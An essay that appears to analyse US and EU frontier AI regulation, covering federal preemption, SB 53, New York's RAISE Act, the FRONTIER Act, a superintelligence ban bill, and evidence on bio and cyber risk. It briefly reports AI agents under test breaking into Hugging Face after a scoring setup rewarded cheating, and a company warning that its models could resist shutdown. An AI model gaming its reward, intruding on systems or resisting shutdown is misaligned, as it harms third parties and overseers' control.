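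In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. But a policy statement does not have the force of law, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept the agency's interpretation of the statute it enforces.

The federal government has had more success against state AI laws through pressure than through legal argument. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. In February the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier AI developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a committee with no votes against it, and then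 died in the state senate. *Vullo* does not forbid this, since the White House may lobby state politicians like anyone else. The White House has less freedom to withhold money. Congress may attach conditions to federal grants if it states them clearly, but a president cannot add new ones on his own.

Only Congress can settle whether states may regulate AI, and so far it has refused to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a three-year ban instead. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing such a ban.

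The industry's case for federal preemption of state AI laws is partly about cost. Its trade group, the CCIA, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a December debate covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He argued that some states require websites to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal data that could prove them, and that small companies may find it cheapest to leave those states.

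Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and give catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This division is close to the one in the nuclear case and makes sense in principle, because a pathogen made in one state would spread to others. But California lost its say over reactor safety to a federal agency that already licensed reactors. If Congress preempted state rules on catastrophic AI risks without setting up a federal regulator, nobody would enforce rules on those risks.

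In November Trahan moved towards a compromise, outlining a new version of the bill that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a federal minimum would not give the industry the single set of rules it wants, because a developer that sells one model across the country would in practice have to satisfy the strictest state, much as pork producers everywhere had to build larger pens or stop selling in California.

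## Rules now written for general-purpose AI

A developer that sells one model in both Europe and America already has to follow laws written specifically for AI. The European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act, and California regulates them under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which explains a federal bill, names Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related state law. By December 2026 Congress had passed no comparable law, but its members had introduced bills proposing measures from compulsory audits to a permanent ban.

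Each of these rules needs a trigger, a fact that determines whether it applies. A use-based rule covers anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring. A model-based rule covers models with a particular property, usually the amount of computation used in training. An entity-based rule covers companies of a particular kind, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research.

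| Rule | Trigger | Main instrument | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on hiring, lending and similar uses | Use | Checks before sale | Drug approval, though most makers check themselves |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Model | Testing, reporting and recall | Control of drugs already on sale |
| California and New York laws | Model and company revenue | Disclosure | The drug-labelling law of 1906 |
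| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Model, then company size | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Nuclear peer review backed by a regulator |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal bill) | What the system can do | Ban, with approval for lesser systems | The ban on private smallpox |
| White House accord | Company's signature | Voluntary audits | Nuclear peer review without a regulator |

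### Use, model or developer

Supporters of use-based rules argue that they leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reply that such rules can burden far more people than rules for developers do. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. Companies would have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment whenever AI made a decision that materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. (They imagine a small business, which the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.)

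Their other objection to use-based rules is stronger. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the businesses that later use it can hardly detect this, let alone correct it, and may even be the victims. Rules for users therefore come too late, because the danger arises during development.

Model-based rules apply to developers but need a way to identify dangerous models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation after a user asked a question, and o1-mini, a smaller version that outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. The threshold also grows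 less effective as training becomes more efficient.

Even counting the operations used to train a model is difficult. Regulators would have to decide whether to include the computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. If a covered model helps design a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold, they would have to decide whether the rules cover the successor too.

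A law could instead apply to models that have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. That is a serious problem if developers do their own testing, but less so if a government agency runs the tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research. They compare AI developers to banks. A drugmaker can rarely make a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer might guard an important training secret badly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and testing a model would reveal neither fault. A developer might also own a capable model that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker one that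 knows a great deal. Each could pass a test on its own, even though the two are dangerous together.

A company could try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already deal with this by looking at who controls the subsidiaries. A harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies too small to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They write that strict rules on possession would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their approach is still the best of the three for discovering new dangers early.

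### The European AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The first two duties do not apply to most free open-source models. (The Act's use-based rules on hiring, lending and similar matters will not start to apply until December 2027.)

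Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It may argue that its model does not pose the risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. This answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, because officials can override the threshold when it misclassifies a model. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

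These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The trade news site Forkast reports that the EU has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

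Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission can usually stop one only after people have started using it. A recall works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers but cannot bring back published weights. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### California and New York

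SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

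SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the state sets no minimum level of safety, so a company that writes a weak safety framework and follows it has complied. The law does make safety promises harder to abandon, because a developer that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, and one that ignores its framework can be taken to court.

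New York's law closely follows California's on who is covered and what they must publish. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so New York cannot stop a release either.

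### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties increase with their size.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
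| Frontier | Any | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; yearly independent audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

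Under the bill, a large developer could not develop or run a frontier model without registering. Registration resembles a licence, but the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that files its details and pays the fee.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute threshold at least every two years and take account of advances in efficiency. The Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, even though those advances are the main reason to lower it. A company could also spend $10 billion on many efficient models and have no obligations, as long as none of them exceeded the threshold.

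The bill's main innovation is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. While the yearly auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA weighs drugs in much the same way, but it has trial results, while a verifier would often have little more than informed guesses.

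The verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that is adequate. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendations, although federal regulations might make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

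Developers would choose their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to check verifiers' independence and revoke the licence of any whose approved models turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had given proper warning. But it would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves wilful misconduct. Few firms would take on the work without some such protection, but it removes the threat of liability, so the system depends heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

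### Stopping a model in an emergency

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that broke such an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, without warning because the danger seemed too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing until 11 March. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would expire by 15 April. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings.

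Courts may not review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A model could be off the market for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The government shut down Anthropic's models for only 19 days in June 2026, so a similar shutdown could begin and end under this bill without ordinary judicial review. The government could also lift an order on the 44th day in return for promises about future models. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, this delay would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, which requires prompt judicial review.

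Challenges to final orders would go to the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn an order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit. The developer would normally have to obey the order while the case was pending.

Even so, the bill's procedure is much better than the letter Anthropic received. The Secretary would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as espionage, or by giving none, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did in June. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic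 risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

States would lose the power to impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

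*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines the banned technology by its abilities and gives no compute threshold. The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet the first description. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes narrower wording that the sponsors used when they unveiled the bill on 23 September, under which a system would have to exceed human performance across most domains.

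*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists different criteria, including an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Engineers could test for these abilities more easily than for general superiority to humans. But AI systems broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, so the ban would cover existing models if that ability alone were enough. A ban that carries prison sentences needs a clearer boundary than these criteria provide. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning applies here too, because a developer facing prison would have good reason not to find out exactly what its model could do.

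Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved the atomic bomb for the government, but this bill's summary includes no exception for the government and bars any "person or entity" from building the banned systems.

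Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. President Trump rejected its aim the day before the sponsors unveiled it, telling the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### The White House accord

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and focuses mainly on internal and external auditors who would assess safety, but it leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

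The FRONTIER Act also relies on auditors, but it would require the largest developers to use verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department and would fine developers that denied them access. A company that abandons the accord breaks no law, but one that publicly and falsely claimed to follow it might be sued for deceiving customers. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced many privacy promises this way.

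### What the elections changed

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That gives them control of committees and subpoenas from January 2027, but they can't legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, that could require as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

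According to National Law Review, Democrats differ over licensing, federal charters, liability and taxation, and the filibuster is likely to favour bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a draft, would instead make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person to do, and would leave state law in place.

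Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of these bills had passed by early December, and any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so the states may legislate sooner than Congress. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January the committees can subpoena a company that refuses, but they cannot order it to withdraw a model.

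## Where the case for state control of AI weakens

The bills before Congress assume that AI models are dangerous enough to justify restricting the companies that build them, and that officials can do this usefully. Critics reply that nobody has proved the danger, and that restrictions will not keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They also argue that regulators will serve the largest companies or fail to understand the technology, and that a government that controls the most capable systems is itself a threat. Some of these objections would defeat almost any control, while others count only against a particular instrument, such as a licence or an emergency order.

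### Whether anyone has proved the danger

The best evidence for doubt comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the chatbots' usual filters against dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five without them (6.6%).

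This is less reassuring than it looks because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make novices ten times as successful, but it can't show whether they made no difference or doubled the success rate.

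The study's conditions could have led it to overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, making it easier than it would be for a criminal working alone. But the participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and two in five of those who had chatbots never uploaded an image to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

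Chatbots help novices much more with desk work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, virology experts without it 22%, and the latest models working alone between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

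This help may have failed to produce success in the laboratory because participants lacked manual skill, which people learn by practice, or because the advice was bad. Better chatbots will remove the first obstacle only slowly, but the next generation of models could remove the second. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said the chatbots often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, researchers at SecureBio and RAND who read the transcripts also found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. The trial is therefore a poor guide to models released since.

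The case for state control is also weaker because biological attacks are extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who points out that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise. AI doesn't increase the number of people who want to kill, but it could give more of them the skill, and nobody knows how many attacks a lack of skill has prevented.

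The evidence on hacking is stronger. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI measured how long a hacking task a model can complete four times out of five, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. Two newer models have since beaten both trends and completed whole attacks on small simulated company networks. But nobody was defending those networks, and AISI says it does not know how well such abilities would work against real systems with defenders.

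AI agents have also broken into real systems without permission. In July 2026, agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Malone News, a partisan newsletter critical of the new bills, blames the test, because OpenAI had switched off its safety filters and the scoring rewarded cheating. That explains the agents' behaviour, but the break-in still happened. Industrial accidents usually have ordinary causes, and the one at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve. The 2026 intrusions show that AI can attack computers on its own, though they were far from catastrophic.

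In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. They call catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, a speculative risk: the true risk may be zero, and research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

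Astronomers, however, could observe the asteroid without anyone's permission. Outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if the company agrees or the law requires it to give them access. The comparison therefore supports compulsory testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also argue that a misaligned system would fail in less critical work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This reasonably describes how careful organisations adopt software, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage while they were still being tested.

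AI companies also warn of the danger themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss as the belief of one camp. Common Dreams cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the company's models could resist being shut down. The article argues that Congress should take the companies at their word and license them. These warnings are weak evidence of the size of the risk, since listing every danger may protect a company from shareholders' lawsuits, and alarming predictions advertise a product's power. They are better evidence that the people who build the models cannot rule the danger out. A company that gives its investors such a warning can hardly claim that a law requiring it to test for the same danger is irrational.

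The objection that the danger is unproven would fail for biology if, in a new trial, novices practised in using current models finished several times as often as people with only the internet. It would fail for hacking if AI agents regularly got into well-defended networks. Until then, the lack of proof is a good reason not to ban models out of general fear, but a poor reason to refuse testing, which is the main way to get that proof.

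### What a delay of months is worth

Restrictions also have to work, and a state can restrict only the developers it has authority over. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI tested two Chinese models that anyone can download and found them about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

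The gap does not shrink steadily. American developers made unusually large gains in the spring of 2026. In August, British and American officials jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from China. It did better than earlier open-weight models but was still far behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped with attacks without refusing.

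If the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can manage tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind, about a third as long. This difference is real but temporary, because the open models reach today's level within the year.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need five months to find and fix them with its help. If the developer releases the model to everyone immediately, attackers have five months to use it against unprepared hospitals. If the developer gives it only to defenders, and an equivalent open-weight model appears four months later, the hospitals are exposed for one month. If the open-weight model takes seven months to appear, they are not exposed. But if the hospitals do nothing with the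 time, the delay only postpones the attacks.

A gap of a few months helps defenders less in biology, where defences take longer to build. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, faster than any previous vaccine. AISI measured only hacking, so the gap in biological ability may be different. Controls on physical supplies do not depend on the gap. In November 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which should make it harder for attackers to get materials whichever model they use.

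Kapoor and Narayanan think that a delay this short cannot justify heavy restrictions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. A government determined to stop the spread of capable models would therefore have to keep adding powers, first requiring licenses for releases, then banning open-weight models, and then perhaps controlling where researchers may travel. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For hacking, this means paying people who report flaws and helping schools and hospitals use AI to test their own systems. For biology, it means checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

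Critics of state control draw their main historical evidence from programs that find software flaws. These have been far faster than human experts for years and are free to download, but defenders had them too, and software became safer. This is a good precedent for tools that find flaws but a weaker one for agents, because people using the older tools still had to work out how to exploit a flaw, whereas the newest agents AISI tested carried out attacks from beginning to end.

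*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer that AI resembles earlier technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. A technology can spread slowly at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. The essay nevertheless concludes that their policies are probably right, because an unusually powerful technology makes it even more important not to slow down the people building defences.

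Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on open models is harder to accept. They admit that promoting such models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend doing it cautiously while staying ready to change course. A government can reverse a subsidy or a licensing rule, but no one can withdraw a model after thousands of people have copied it. This is a good reason to test the most capable open-weight models before release, though it does not justify banning all of them. They come close to accepting this, since they say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

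The objection about delay would lose most of its force if the gap grew from months to years, or if the leading foreign developers agreed to similar limits. According to the Common Dreams article, an agreement with China is possible because the most advanced chips come from only a few factories, which inspectors could watch. The article also reports that after his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump rejected cooperation apart from a channel for communicating about incidents.

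Even now, the objection applies only to restrictions meant to stop people from misusing a model. If an agent escapes from a company's own test, the existence of a similar model in China doesn't affect the company's security. A state can therefore require developers to contain their own systems without worrying that a foreign rival will catch up.

### Who the regulator serves and what it knows

A well-designed law can still benefit the wrong people. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit and shape how it works. Meat inspection is a standard example. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses, and Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act within months. The largest packers were already used to federal inspection, which Congress had introduced in 1891 after European countries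 restricted American meat. Much of the fight in 1906 was about who would pay for inspection. The original bill charged the packers, but the Treasury ended up paying the inspectors, while smaller firms had to meet the new standards at their own expense.

The historian Gabriel Kolko rightly concluded in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big meatpackers welcomed regulation, especially when it fell mainly on their smaller competitors. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 gave the big firms a subsidy and an advantage, but it also gave the public inspected meat. Until 1967 the Act did not cover packers that sold only within their own state, so some small rivals were exempt.

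Malone News says the same thing is happening in AI, and notes that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. A company may ask for regulation because it wants to burden its rivals, to have one national law instead of fifty, or because it is worried, and its public statements look much the same in each case. The text of a law is better evidence. In 1906 Congress gave the largest firms free inspection, whereas California's law and the FRONTIER Act put their heaviest duties on the largest companies.

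If every capable model needed a licence, small companies would find it much harder than large ones to get one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a market with few models is also less safe, because a flaw in one model then affects every product built on it. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The worry that regulation favours incumbents is therefore a strong objection to universal licensing, but a weak one to duties that grow with a company's size. It would not hold at all against a law that exempted small firms, had public standards, and applied them equally to newcomers and established companies.

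The worry about competence is harder to answer. A government can learn to test AI, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers more than 30 systems it tested in two years. But AISI's tests soon become too easy. By May 2026 the newest models succeeded at almost all of its longest hacking tasks, and AISI could measure them only by limiting how much text they could process on each task. AISI is building harder tests, but it has to keep doing so every few months, and a regulator can't tell how dangerous a model is if even the hardest test is too easy.

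Good testers are also expensive. Pay for most American federal employees on the general pay scale is capped at about $200,000 a year, and AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study of computer-based biology tasks, joined OpenAI in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

The same article reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab could therefore get two-thirds of its money from companies whose models it may have to criticise. Drug companies also pay for the FDA's reviewers, but the law requires them to, and a company cannot reduce its fee because it dislikes a decision. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would raise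 the same money and leave Britain much less dependent on them.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which they blame on decades of accumulated procedure and the number of people who can block a decision. But this weakness also counts against their own proposal, resilience. One competent agency can test the models of half a dozen companies, while protecting every school, hospital and power grid takes money from Congress, cooperation between many agencies, and action by thousands of local bodies. They admit that resilience needs far more people to act, and that this is partly why governments prefer to restrict companies. A state too weak to examine a few AI developers is unlikely to manage the larger task.

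The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) objects to putting all the expertise in one agency. No country created a Department of Electricity to write a single code for houses, toys and aeroplanes. Instead, builders follow wiring rules and toaster makers follow product rules. The United States did put nuclear energy under one commission, and the article says many analysts blame this for the slow licensing of new plants. The article does not oppose regulation, since it also argues that Congress was too lenient with the early internet.

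The comparison is right about most uses of AI, since a bank regulator, for example, understands lending better than an AI agency would. It is less convincing for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because no existing regulator is responsible for that ability until someone uses it. The article makes an exception for fears of malevolent superintelligence, which it describes as closer to science fiction than to science. Its argument therefore depends on the same judgement about the evidence as the objection that the danger is unproven.

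### When the state is the danger

The case for state control assumes a government that wants to protect the public, but governments also spy on their citizens and punish critics. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers, or roughly one for every 60 people in the country. The number of people it could recruit limited how much it could read and hear.

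AI removes most of that limit. Suppose each of those 16 million people produced 15,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads) in messages and phone calls every day, and a model could read a million tokens for ten cents. The model would make mistakes, as the informers did, but reading everything would cost $24,000 a day, or less than $9 million a year.

A government could carry out mass surveillance with an ordinary model it had downloaded, so denying officials the power to regulate frontier developers would not prevent it. Preventing it would require laws that limit what the government may collect and read, and courts that enforce them. The power to block a company's model also differs from the power to use it, since an inspector who refuses to approve a dangerous chatbot does not gain access to anyone's messages.

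A government that can shut down a company's product can demand favours in return for leaving it alone, including permission to use the product in ways the company would otherwise refuse. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again, as it did against Anthropic, if a company did not "cooperate". It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice.

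The Common Dreams article supports licensing, but it too warns that a licensing system must not let any administration extract favours such as unrestricted military access to AI models. Its own proposal would make that hard to prevent. A company would need a federal licence to sell shares, so the official who decides on the licence would control more than $100 billion of the company's funding. Few executives would refuse that official an unrelated request. A narrower licence, covering only the release of one model, would give officials much less to bargain with.

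Narayanan and Kapoor argue that measures against either of two AI dangers can make the other worse. Letting only a few closely watched organisations build advanced AI makes sense if the main danger is a system that nobody can control. If the main danger is that people will use AI to dominate others, it makes sense to spread the technology widely, so that no government or company has much more of it than everyone else. They think this second danger, which includes mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and growing inequality, is much more likely.

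The case against state control depends on who would hold power without it. If frontier models were left unregulated, a handful of companies would still own the best ones. Open-weight models spread power more widely, but they also give the same abilities to other governments, including authoritarian ones. A regulator that answers to a legislature and the courts is at least bound by rules that outsiders can enforce.

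Fear of the state would be a much weaker objection to a law that named the dangers it covered, such as help with pathogens or attacks on computers, and did not cover opinions. The agency enforcing it would have to publish its reasons, defend them promptly in court, and ask only for measures that reduce the danger it had named. Congress could also keep the agency separate from the military and the intelligence services, which want to use the models. The objection to public ownership would remain strong, since the state would then have both the models and the power to restrict them.

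### Ordinary and extraordinary restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the better the justification it needs. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it rests on expected harm instead of harm that has happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They do not list which interventions are extraordinary, but the test is easy to apply to the main proposals.

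| Measure | Rests on expected harm | Restricts people who are not directly responsible | Bypasses normal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report accidents, set by statute | No | No | No |
| Testing before release, set by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks on DNA orders, set by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on open-weight models, set by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidential order against one developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

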